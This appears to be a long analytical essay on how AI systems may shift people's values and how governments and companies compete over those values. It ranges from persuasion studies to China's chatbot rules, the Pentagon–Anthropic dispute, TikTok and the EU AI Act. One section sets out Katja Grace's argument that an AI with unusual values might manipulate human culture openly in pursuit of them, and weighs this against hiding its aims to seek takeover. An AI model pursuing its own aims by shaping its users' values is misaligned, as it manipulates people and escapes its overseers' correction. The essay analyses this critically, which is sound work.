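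The researchers confirmed no cases for value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because they could detect one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A person whose values had really changed would probably feel no regret. Lukes's third dimension of power always presents this difficulty. Tracking people over months and asking them to rank their values at the start and the end would be a better test.

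The figures are also less reliable than they look. Anthropic was studying its own product and used Claude to rate the conversations. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a moderate case that Claude rated as severe would still count as within one level.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received positive ratings more often than average. A developer that uses such ratings in post-training may therefore teach its system to give more verdicts and write more scripts, even if nobody at the company wants users to depend on it.

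## How individual changes become changes in a society

Experiments measure how much an AI system changes the people who use it. A society also contains people who never open the system, people whose opinions drift back within a month, and people who use a rival with the opposite slant. The effect on a society's average opinion is therefore roughly a product:

change in the average = share of people reached × average shift × fraction of the shift that lasts × number of exposures

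The number of exposures belongs in the product only if their effects add up. Here are two examples with invented numbers, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Share reached | Average shift | Fraction that lasts | Exposures | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign's chatbot | 10% | 5 | 40% | 1 | 0.2 |
| A slanted default assistant | 60% | 0.5 | 40% | 10 | 1.2 |

One conversation with the assistant has a tenth of the effect of one with the campaign's chatbot, but the assistant moves the average six times as far as the campaign does. If only each person's first conversation with the assistant had any effect, the assistant would move the average by 0.12 points, less than the campaign does.

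Now suppose the assistant's audience splits between two systems with opposite slants, with 40% of the population using one and 20% using the other. Each user still moves by 2 points, but the two groups move in opposite directions, so the national average moves by only 0.4 points. The groups end up 4 points further apart, which a survey reporting only the national average would not show.

The product also leaves out the effect of what people tell one another. Word of mouth extended RTLM's influence to neighbouring villages in Rwanda but did little to spread foreign news among students in Beijing. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model, communication between people could either enlarge or shrink a small bias.

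### The bottleneck of exposure

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps: receiving a message, and then accepting or rejecting it. Experiments on AI persuasion pay people to receive the message, but a real campaign has to compete for their attention.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of persuading one voter, counting both the cost of reaching people and the share of them who change their minds. As an invented example, if a campaign spends $3 for each voter who finishes a conversation, and one in 20 of those conversations changes a mind, each persuaded voter costs $60. The paper's simulations, which used figures from real campaigns, gave a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. But the researchers judged traditional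 methods much easier to use on a large scale. A campaign can show an advertisement to millions of people who did not ask for it, whereas a conversation requires each person to agree to take part.

Newer chatbots have been more persuasive than real advertisements, which should lower the cost per persuaded voter but does not make voters more willing to talk to them. In their study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues call this willingness a "critical bottleneck" because it is unclear whether people will hold long, demanding political conversations without being paid.

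The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that an average message with a huge audience usually has more effect than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The contest between AI and human experts supports the point about persuasiveness, since the AI's effect was less than three times that of randomly chosen online workers.

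If exposure is the main limit on influence, the ability to write unlimited text gives a campaign little influence by itself. It could use AI to write a thousand times as many posts, but people would not spend a thousand times as long reading them. The company behind a popular assistant is in a much better position, because its users come to it every day for other reasons. But not all of those users are exposed to the assistant's slant on immigration, for example, because some ask only for recipes.

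Control over exposure could matter even when opponents are evenly matched. If both sides in a referendum use the best available models, their efforts may roughly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying those models could still tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for. They also consider the possibility that cheap persuasion instead helps small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

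### Whether repeated exposures add up

The default assistant's large effect in the table depends on ten exposures having ten times the effect of one. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of partisan news accumulate. They recruited 7,393 people to read a short article for or against legalising marijuana, or one about grocery shopping, and invited them back a week later to read another. The effect of a single article could last about a week, but they concluded that they would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect whether a second article added to the effect of the first.

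Detecting the effect of a second article probably takes more people, because the second article probably adds less than the first and an effect half as large takes about four times as many people to detect. In one earlier experiment that Baum and colleagues review, a second round of partisan editorials polarised readers further, but by less than the first. In another, repetition had no additional effect.

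Repetition can affect people in opposite ways. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. People who were well disposed towards scientific authority found the messages easier to understand each time and became more supportive of action. The others found them exhausting and became less supportive. Repeated exposure to the same slant might therefore divide an audience more than it shifts the audience's overall view.

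Fading also limits how far repeated effects can build up. Suppose one conversation a month moves a user by 0.5 points, and 60% of any earlier shift disappears before the next. The total shift would be 0.5 points after the first conversation, 0.7 after the second, and 0.78 after the third. It would never pass 0.84, and it would fade away once the user stopped. Without fading, ten conversations would add up to 5 points.

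An AI's effect on people seems to fade mostly but not completely, since about a seventh of its effect in the contest with experts lasted for months. If these small lasting effects add up, years of conversations with a slanted assistant could change people a great deal. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers have yet to test this.

### Changing minds and changing generations

A society's values can change even if nobody changes their mind, because young people gradually replace old ones. Suppose that each year 2% of the adult population is replaced by people who score 10 points higher on some value. The average then rises by 0.2 points a year. This is no more than the campaign in the table achieved, but it happens every year, so the average rises by 4 points over 20 years.

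In 2020, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey compared two accounts of how individuals change. In one, people keep updating their views in response to new information, and the changes last. In the other, people settle into their views early in life, and their later survey answers vary around a fixed point. Kiley and Vaisey tested these accounts using data from the General Social Survey, in which the same Americans answered the same questions three times over four years.

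Suppose a man expressed confidence in the Supreme Court in 2006 but not in 2008. If he had changed his mind, his 2008 answer should predict his 2010 answer better than his 2006 answer does. If his view was settled and he was just in a bad mood in 2008, the two earlier answers should predict it equally well. Across 183 questions, the results varied, but overall they fitted the settled-view explanation better. Most changes were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on questions about public behaviour and prominent issues.

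Adults can still change quickly. American approval of same-sex relationships rose by over 11 percentage points in 1992 and 1993, when only about 4% of adults could have been new to the population. Even if every newcomer had approved and everyone who died had disapproved, replacement would have explained about a third of the rise. Kiley and Vaisey also studied ordinary years, before people could talk to persuasive AI. But AI's effects fade as one would expect if most adults have settled views and return to them.

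On this account, a controller who wants lasting influence should try to reach people before their views settle. The evidence from Berlusconi's television channels only partly supports this, because the channels influenced people over 55 about as much as children under ten.

### Children and schools

Children already use AI for company. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. The company Curio sells stuffed animals that use a language model to talk to children as young as three.

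Stubborn mothers, in whom C. S. Lewis put some trust, can compete with an AI system only if their children spend time with them. Knox and colleagues list a decline in human influence relative to AI among the harms that AI companions might cause. They also point out that a relationship with an AI companion has no natural end. A teacher usually has a class for a year or two, but a child could keep the same companion into adulthood. Some adult users of the companion app Replika have reported feeling guilty at the thought of abandoning theirs. Knox and colleagues did not test these hypotheses about harm, and they accept that companions may also improve people's relationships with other humans.

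Unlike campaigns, schools reach nearly every child of a given age for several years, and evidence suggests that what their textbooks teach can change students' political views. Chinese provinces introduced a new politics curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010, and the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues used this difference in timing to study its effects on students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum trusted government officials more and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended.

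An education ministry that chose one AI tutor for all its schools would have similar control, but parents would find the tutor harder to check than a textbook. They can read a textbook, which is the same for every child, but a tutor's slant may appear only across thousands of private conversations.

The effect on the country would also be slow. Suppose the tutor left each school-leaver 2 points away from where they would otherwise have been. If school-leavers replace 2% of adults each year, the national average would move by 0.04 points a year, or 0.4 after a decade. Surveys of adults could easily miss this shift. By the time they detected it, ten cohorts would have left school, and choosing a different tutor would not undo the change in their views.

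### Feedback between models and users

Developers train new models partly on what people wrote and preferred while using the old ones. If a model changes its users' views, its successor may learn the changed views and pass them on to more people. Some researchers fear this will end in value lock-in, where a society's values stop changing or become very hard to change.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this loop. A group of people are trying to estimate some unknown quantity. Each person makes their own imperfect measurements and also listens to an AI system, which forms its view from everyone's stated beliefs. People take the AI's view as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become more confident than they should be. The AI learns from their confidence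 and returns it to them, and the error grows if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means considering someone else's belief as reliable as one's own. With 100 users, the group locks in a false belief if both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1. In simulations, groups with a product of 0.9 approached the truth, while every group with a product of 1.1 settled on a wrong answer.

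The condition is probably harder to meet than it looks, even for a system with millions of users, because such an AI presumably gives each user very little weight. If it averages their views, its trust in each user is one divided by the number of users. The condition then requires people to trust the AI more than themselves, which is much less likely. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking could break the loop. Their model also concerns questions with a true answer. For values, which may not have one, it can at most explain how people converge and grow certain.

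Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with different opinions on four topics from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played a trusted authority that summarised everyone's views and reported back to them. On each topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This result depends on how language models respond to instructions to trust an authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

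Qiu and colleagues' only evidence from real people comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. By their main measure, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward each of the three times the website switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

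They call this early-stage evidence, and it is weak evidence about values. If more users ask about the same election, their messages become less varied even if they disagree about it as much as before. People may also have used each new version for different tasks.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

An assistant that adapts to each user would seem less likely to make everyone alike. Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine a different danger, which is that such an assistant slows down changes in its user's values. In their model, each person has an assistant that learns the person's values from past behaviour. At each step,

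V(next) = V + a(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(F − V) + a small random change

M(next) = M + u(V − M)

V stands for the user's values and M for the assistant's picture of them. E is the set of values that would work best in present conditions, and F is the average of the user's friends' values. The assistant pulls the user towards M with strength a, experience pulls the user towards E with strength w, and friends pull the user towards F with strength s. The assistant updates M at speed u.

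If conditions change steadily, the user always lags behind them. Leaving out friends and random changes, Tomašev and colleagues' solution gives a lag of

(a + u) / (u × w) steps

With the standard settings (a and u both 0.1, w 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant has more influence (a at 0.5), the lag grows to 120 steps. If a stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates its picture faster (u at 0.5), the lag is 24 steps.

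This delay would end if conditions stopped changing, because the user would catch up with them and the assistant would catch up with the user. The delay could get worse if laws and institutions follow public opinion, because users who change slowly would then slow the institutions down too.

In this version of the model, the developer does not influence the direction in which values change. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a developer that builds in its own values, which pull every assistant's picture towards a fixed point C. Suppose two groups never meet, conditions suit a value of +1 for one and −1 for the other, and the developer's pull on the assistant is as strong as the user's. If C is 0, the standard settings bring the groups to +0.5 and −0.5. If C is +1, the same equations leave the first group at +1 and bring the second to 0. The distance between the groups halves in both cases,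 but the average stays at 0 in the first case and moves towards the developer's values, to +0.5, in the second.

These results all come from mathematics and simulation. The steps do not correspond to months or years, and nobody has measured the strengths in real users. The model has no births or deaths, so it cannot show whether a new generation would end the delay. It also treats every change in conditions as one that people ought to follow, though Tomašev and colleagues concede that holding on to old values might protect people if a society began to abandon human rights.

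### Homogenised language and opinion

There is better evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. In 2023, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He compared essays written alone or with help from a language model. InstructGPT made the essays more similar, but an earlier model without the same post-training did not. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the sentences people wrote themselves remained as varied as before.

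Other studies have found changes in people's own words. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers in academic talks on YouTube began to use words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often. In an experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, AI suggestions made Ind"participants write more like Americans, including about their own food and festivals. The second finding is closer to a change in values, since a description written for outsiders may leave out the details that matter to people who celebrate the festival. But a person can say "delve" or accept a bland description of Diwali without changing which values they put first.

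It is harder to establish that language models make people's opinions more alike. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries, which found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of the language models it tested. People who consult these models therefore see a narrower range of answers than they would get from other people. This could make opinions more alike over time, but the study compared people with models and did not measure whether people's opinions changed.

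AI also makes such changes harder to measure. Researchers often study a culture through what its members write, and AI now writes a growing share of social media posts. If posts become more alike, the people posting them may have become more alike, or they may only be using the same model to write. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that AI is now both a tool for measuring culture and a force that changes it, so they expect more precise measurements of a culture to come with worse forecasts of where it is going. Surveys that ask the same people about their values year after year would avoid part of this problem, provided that people answer without AI.

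### Change that no controller chose

The researcher Katja Grace argues that an AI system with unusual values could promote them without taking over the world. People's values change all the time. The same person might want glory or a quiet life, and eleven children or none, depending on when they were born. Anyone eloquent and persistent can influence these changes, and an AI that talks to billions of people could do so just by taking its own values for granted.

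Grace's example is an AI that wants there to be red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag with that pattern and attach it to a cause likely to spread, or coin a slang word and use it until people picked it up. Grace thinks this would serve the AI better than hiding its aims for a small chance of total control. Partial influence brings a partial reward, and she sees no reason to think that an AI would gain disproportionately more by taking everything. If she is right, AI systems may try to change human values openly, well before they are capable of taking over.

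The argument is strongest on exposure, because a popular assistant already has the audience that a campaign would have to buy. It is weaker on persistence, because people use systems from several companies, which replace them often. A taste for stripes would have to survive retraining and competition from models without it. Grace also limits her claim mainly to surface values, such as fashions in flags and slang, which are easier to change than how people rank freedom and security. A reader of her essay replied that an AI could want more than a few flags, and that one trying to make people spend all their time on its stripes would be a real problem.

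An AI system can change people's values without aiming to. The unintended leanings that models already have could spread in the same way as values promoted by a deliberate campaign, but the model would not adapt if its leanings failed to spread.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose some control over their values without any person or AI gaining power. If everyone in a town asked the same assistant which local issues mattered, and it never mentioned the polluted river, they might stop thinking about whether to clean it up. They would have lost some of their ability to set goals, even though they still elected the council and could achieve the goals they did set.

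Grace doubts that such changes would always be bad. If people enjoy talking to one another and their slang also happens to satisfy an AI's odd taste, everyone may be better off. Unlike a maker of ploughs, the developer could also retrain the model and change every copy at once. But it would first have to notice that its users were changing and that its model was the cause.

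## How governments and companies compete over the values in AI systems

A government that fears a foreign chatbot could change its citizens' values can ban the chatbot, or it can take control of one itself. It does not have to be sure that chatbots have this power. Acting pays whenever

p × V > c

where p is the probability that control over the chatbot brings influence, V is the damage if a rival gains that influence, and c is the cost of acting. Suppose a ministry puts the damage at €1 billion and the cost of a ban at €20 million. It should then ban the chatbot if it sees more than a 2% chance that the influence is real.

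Suppose the true chance is 1%, but two rival governments believe it is 30%. Each will spend far too much, and neither will easily discover its mistake. Changes in values take years to measure, and a government that has banned a chatbot cannot see what would have happened without the ban. Each may also treat the other's precautions as evidence that the danger is real. The contest can therefore grow even if the chatbots change hardly anyone's values.

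Companies also compete over values to win customers. Some customers dislike the values they detect in one company's model and prefer another's, and Elon Musk has promoted Grok on this basis. Governments are large customers too, so a company can win or lose a contract over what its model will do.

### China's rules for chatbots

Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", in the translation AGORA provides. The Communist Party lists twelve such values, including patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. They are too vague to give engineers much guidance, but the same article also bans specific content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. The government says it gives equal weight to development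 and security. Some of its other rules, such as those against discrimination, have counterparts in democracies.

Before launching a chatbot in China that could influence public opinion, a company must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard explains how to test the model. It must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political, and the model must also give acceptable answers.

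Counting only refusals would miss much of the effect of such rules. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They distinguished hard censorship (a refusal or an error message) from soft censorship (an answer that leaves out or plays down something important). They found some censorship in models from every region, mostly directed at the developer's home audience. Each model usually relied on one form or the other.

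*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a similar difference within four Chinese models. When the models did not help with a political question in English, they usually refused openly. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers were deflections that neither refused nor helped, compared with 2% in English.

A deflection may suit a censor better than a refusal if censorship works partly by hiding what people are missing, as it did with Chen and Yang's students. A user who gets a refusal at least learns that there is something to look for, but one who gets a bland paragraph may think the question has no better answer.

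Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerated much criticism but deleted posts that could bring people together to act. The four models' developers may have trained them to make a similar distinction. When researchers asked the models to label texts, three classed political criticism with little potential for organising people as non-mobilising 95% of the time. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to label some texts, so its results are not comparable. However, refusals were not limited to texts about organising, and none of these findings show how the models affect their users.

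### What American agencies may buy

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives the order's aim as protecting Americans from AI answers distorted by ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them.

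The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This allows a slant that the developer discloses, which resembles the view that influence is manipulative only if it is hidden. Agencies can make further exceptions for national security systems, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

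The order covers only what the government buys, so companies can still sell any model to the public. Supporters can fairly argue that a customer may choose its supplier. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of the models the government buys, and many Americans regard these principles as a matter of basic fairness. A developer that wants government contracts has to follow the administration's view of which position is neutral.

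The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a model description, and must give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask about training and system prompts, which outsiders rarely see.

The order has clearly changed the paperwork, but it is hard to find evidence that it has changed the models. In June 2026, The Washington Post still found that even Gab's chatbot gave left-leaning answers. Such answers would not necessarily violate the order, which forbids only intentional leanings.

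American politicians also worry about models from China. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees criticised American companies for adopting Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies like these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform well. The chairmen called them a security risk that would take years to remove. They wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

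A leaning like the one Bladon and Bent found in Qwen would be part of the model's weights, so it would be present wherever the model ran. In 2025, a US government testing centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government, but Buyl and colleagues found similar differences. However, a company that uses such a model to write code may never encounter its political leaning, and can retrain the model if that happens. The chairmen's argument is therefore stronger for a chatbot that discusses the news than for a programming tool.

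### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Among other restrictions, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to replace these terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the other restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

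The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons for keeping the limits. The company did not think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws do not address, and that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

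The Pentagon held that the government, not a company, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that other vendors had raised no such concerns and would never have a veto over his department. According to Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyers warned that undisclosed limits based on a company's private morality could endanger people. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that the military cannot plan properly if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. A commander who relies on a model in battle has good reason to want to know its limits in advance.

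On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with hostile powers in mind, or use a law for goods essential to national defence to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats implied contradictory views of Claude, as both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time, but some OpenAI and Google employees later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

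The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government first suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's public criticism. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its speech.

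She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with its fears. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his senior officials was still negotiating and told Amodei by email, "I think we are very close here". In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" implied bad intent. The majority disagreed, holding that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

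On this reading, a company that trains its model to decline certain tasks is manipulating the product. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could change Claude after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority therefore accepted that a company's ordinary ability to influence its own model can itself be a security risk. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" as expected.

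Buyers cannot determine a model's leanings by inspecting its weights, whether the model comes from Anthropic or from the companies that still supply the Pentagon. Anthropic differed from those companies in openly insisting on limits, so in practice the government was excluding a supplier over its values. The government would say it was excluding Anthropic for refusing to leave decisions about those limits to the military.

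The evidence that Claude would fail soldiers is also fairly weak. The appeals court cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. In the California case, the government cited refusals at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. But no test can cover every situation in a war, and the Pentagon need not wait for a failure before changing suppliers.

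Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop deception and sabotage. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, asks whether a cloud company that cuts off customers for not paying would also count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes similar objections.

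Because the two laws use different words, both rulings can stand, and the ban under the second law remains in force. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because contract talks failed, and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public advocacy. It also doubted that the label had hurt the company much, since Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might find it much harder to refuse.

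Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. News reports up to 5 December mentioned no decision.

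### Who controls TikTok's American feed

In 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the app's American business or face a ban. One reason was the fear that China's government could use the feed to change American opinion. TikTok argued that the law violated its users' freedom of speech. The government's lawyers acknowledged in court that they had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the data TikTok collects, without relying on the fear of manipulation.

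On 22 January 2026, a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Its main investors include the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The joint venture decides what to remove from the platform, retrains the feed algorithm on American users' data and keeps the algorithm in Oracle's cloud.

ByteDance may still have some influence over TikTok's algorithm. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, point out that ByteDance seems to own the underlying algorithm and license it to the joint venture. The terms of the licence are secret and could forbid some changes. Retraining might also fail to remove a slant ByteDance had already built in. MacCarthy and Schonander want the joint venture to publish the terms and let outside researchers test the feed.

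Others worry more about TikTok's new owners. Oracle's Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump, and the law effectively let the president choose the buyers. Sarah Bauerle-Danzman, who studies national security and investment, asks in NewsOne's *Understanding TikTok's New Ownership* whether the country is "trading one form of undue state influence for another".

Within days of the transfer, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. Many people downloaded rival apps, and California's governor called for an investigation. Eight academics then compared view counts for more than 100,000 videos on these and other subjects. Views had fallen almost to zero for political videos, but also for videos about recipes and the Oscars. According to KIOS's *Researchers say no evidence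 of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), a data centre outage was the likely cause, and views of all kinds of video began to recover afterwards.

This is good evidence against a sudden, large suppression of those subjects. But the study would not have detected the removal of a few videos, and the researchers could not check users' claims that TikTok blocked the word "Epstein" in private messages. The study also covered only the weeks around the transfer. To detect any gradual change that retraining causes in the feed, researchers will need to make comparisons over months, preferably using data that TikTok does not now share.

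The episode also shows that people readily suspect manipulation once they distrust an owner. Many users blamed the new owners for what was apparently a technical fault, just as others had suspected Beijing when they saw an odd video in their feeds.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain ways of influencing people. The stated reason is to protect people's autonomy and free choice. The Act does not tell developers which political values a chatbot should have. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

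The ban on manipulation applies only if an AI system passes all of the following tests.

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
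4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Either an aim or an effect satisfies the second test, so a company's good intentions are not enough to exempt it. The Act's preamble adds that the harm need not be intended. The European Commission's guidelines also say that a system can fall under the ban if it learned manipulative techniques during training without its developer intending it. This is broader than the definitions of manipulation that require intent, although the word "purposefully" in the first test leaves this open to dispute.

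The test of harm narrows the ban again. The preamble mentions serious effects on health or finances, and it includes harm that builds up over time. Ordinary advertising is usually lawful. Here is how the tests might apply to three invented cases:

| Case | Manipulative technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion app learns to frighten lonely users into spending their savings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
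| A writing assistant quietly favours one side in essays on the death penalty | Perhaps | Hard to show | Probably not |
| A chatbot openly argues for higher taxes, using accurate facts | No | No | No |

The second case is closest to the studies of AI and opinion, and the ban would probably not cover it. The AI assistant in the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues changed attitudes, but the Act requires a changed decision and significant harm. A gradual change in how people rank their values would be even harder to bring under the ban, because it might not be visible in any single decision, and people who had adopted the new values might not see any harm.

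A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation, with similar tests of effect and harm. The Act also treats AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which adds duties but does not ban them. A general chatbot that favours one party would not obviously fall into this category, because its developer did not build it for campaigning.

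### Models built for one country

Some governments and universities build their own models to avoid depending on American or Chinese ones. In September 2025, two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a model called Apertus. They published its weights and described its training data, which cover over 1,000 languages, so outsiders can check far more than with most commercial models. They also wrote a charter for contested questions, based on Swiss constitutional values and traditions such as neutrality and the search for consensus, and used it in post-training.

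Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025. The company says it wants a system that knows Arabic dialects, Islamic culture and the region's heritage better than foreign systems do. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with Indian writers suggested that foreign systems are indeed weaker on local culture. A Saudi who asks for advice on a family matter may reasonably prefer an answer that takes Islamic customs for granted.

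A model of this kind may express the values of the people or those of the state that pays for it. These can differ greatly in a monarchy without national elections, where citizens cannot easily object to how a state-owned company defines their values. The Swiss developers published their charter, so Swiss people can at least dispute it, but it is still a few researchers' view of what the country stands for.

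National models also have to attract users. A government can decide which values its own model favours, but most people choose a chatbot for how well it works, and the best models come from companies with far more money. The government can still get its model used by putting it in schools and public offices, or by blocking foreign rivals, as China does. Otherwise, its citizens may keep asking American chatbots for advice, however well its own model reflects local values.

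## When AI makes disagreements over values worse, and when it eases them

A government can build a chatbot around national values, but its citizens also disagree with one another about values. Their conflicts are much older than AI. AI gives them new things to disagree about, and many people on both sides ask the same chatbot for advice.

### One default for both sides

In 1990, someone who wanted advice about an abortion might have asked a priest, a doctor or a friend, and people with different convictions would have gone to different advisers. Today they may all ask the same chatbot. Its developer has to choose how it responds by default. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights can't both have the default they want, so their moral dispute becomes a dispute over how the chatbot is set up.

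A chatbot's defaults cover vocabulary as well as arguments. It usually has to use either "foetus" or "unborn child", and either "illegal" or "undocumented" immigrant, and many people regard using the other side's term as a concession. Donald Trump's order against "woke AI" and Elon Musk's repeated changes to Grok were both attempts to shift such defaults.

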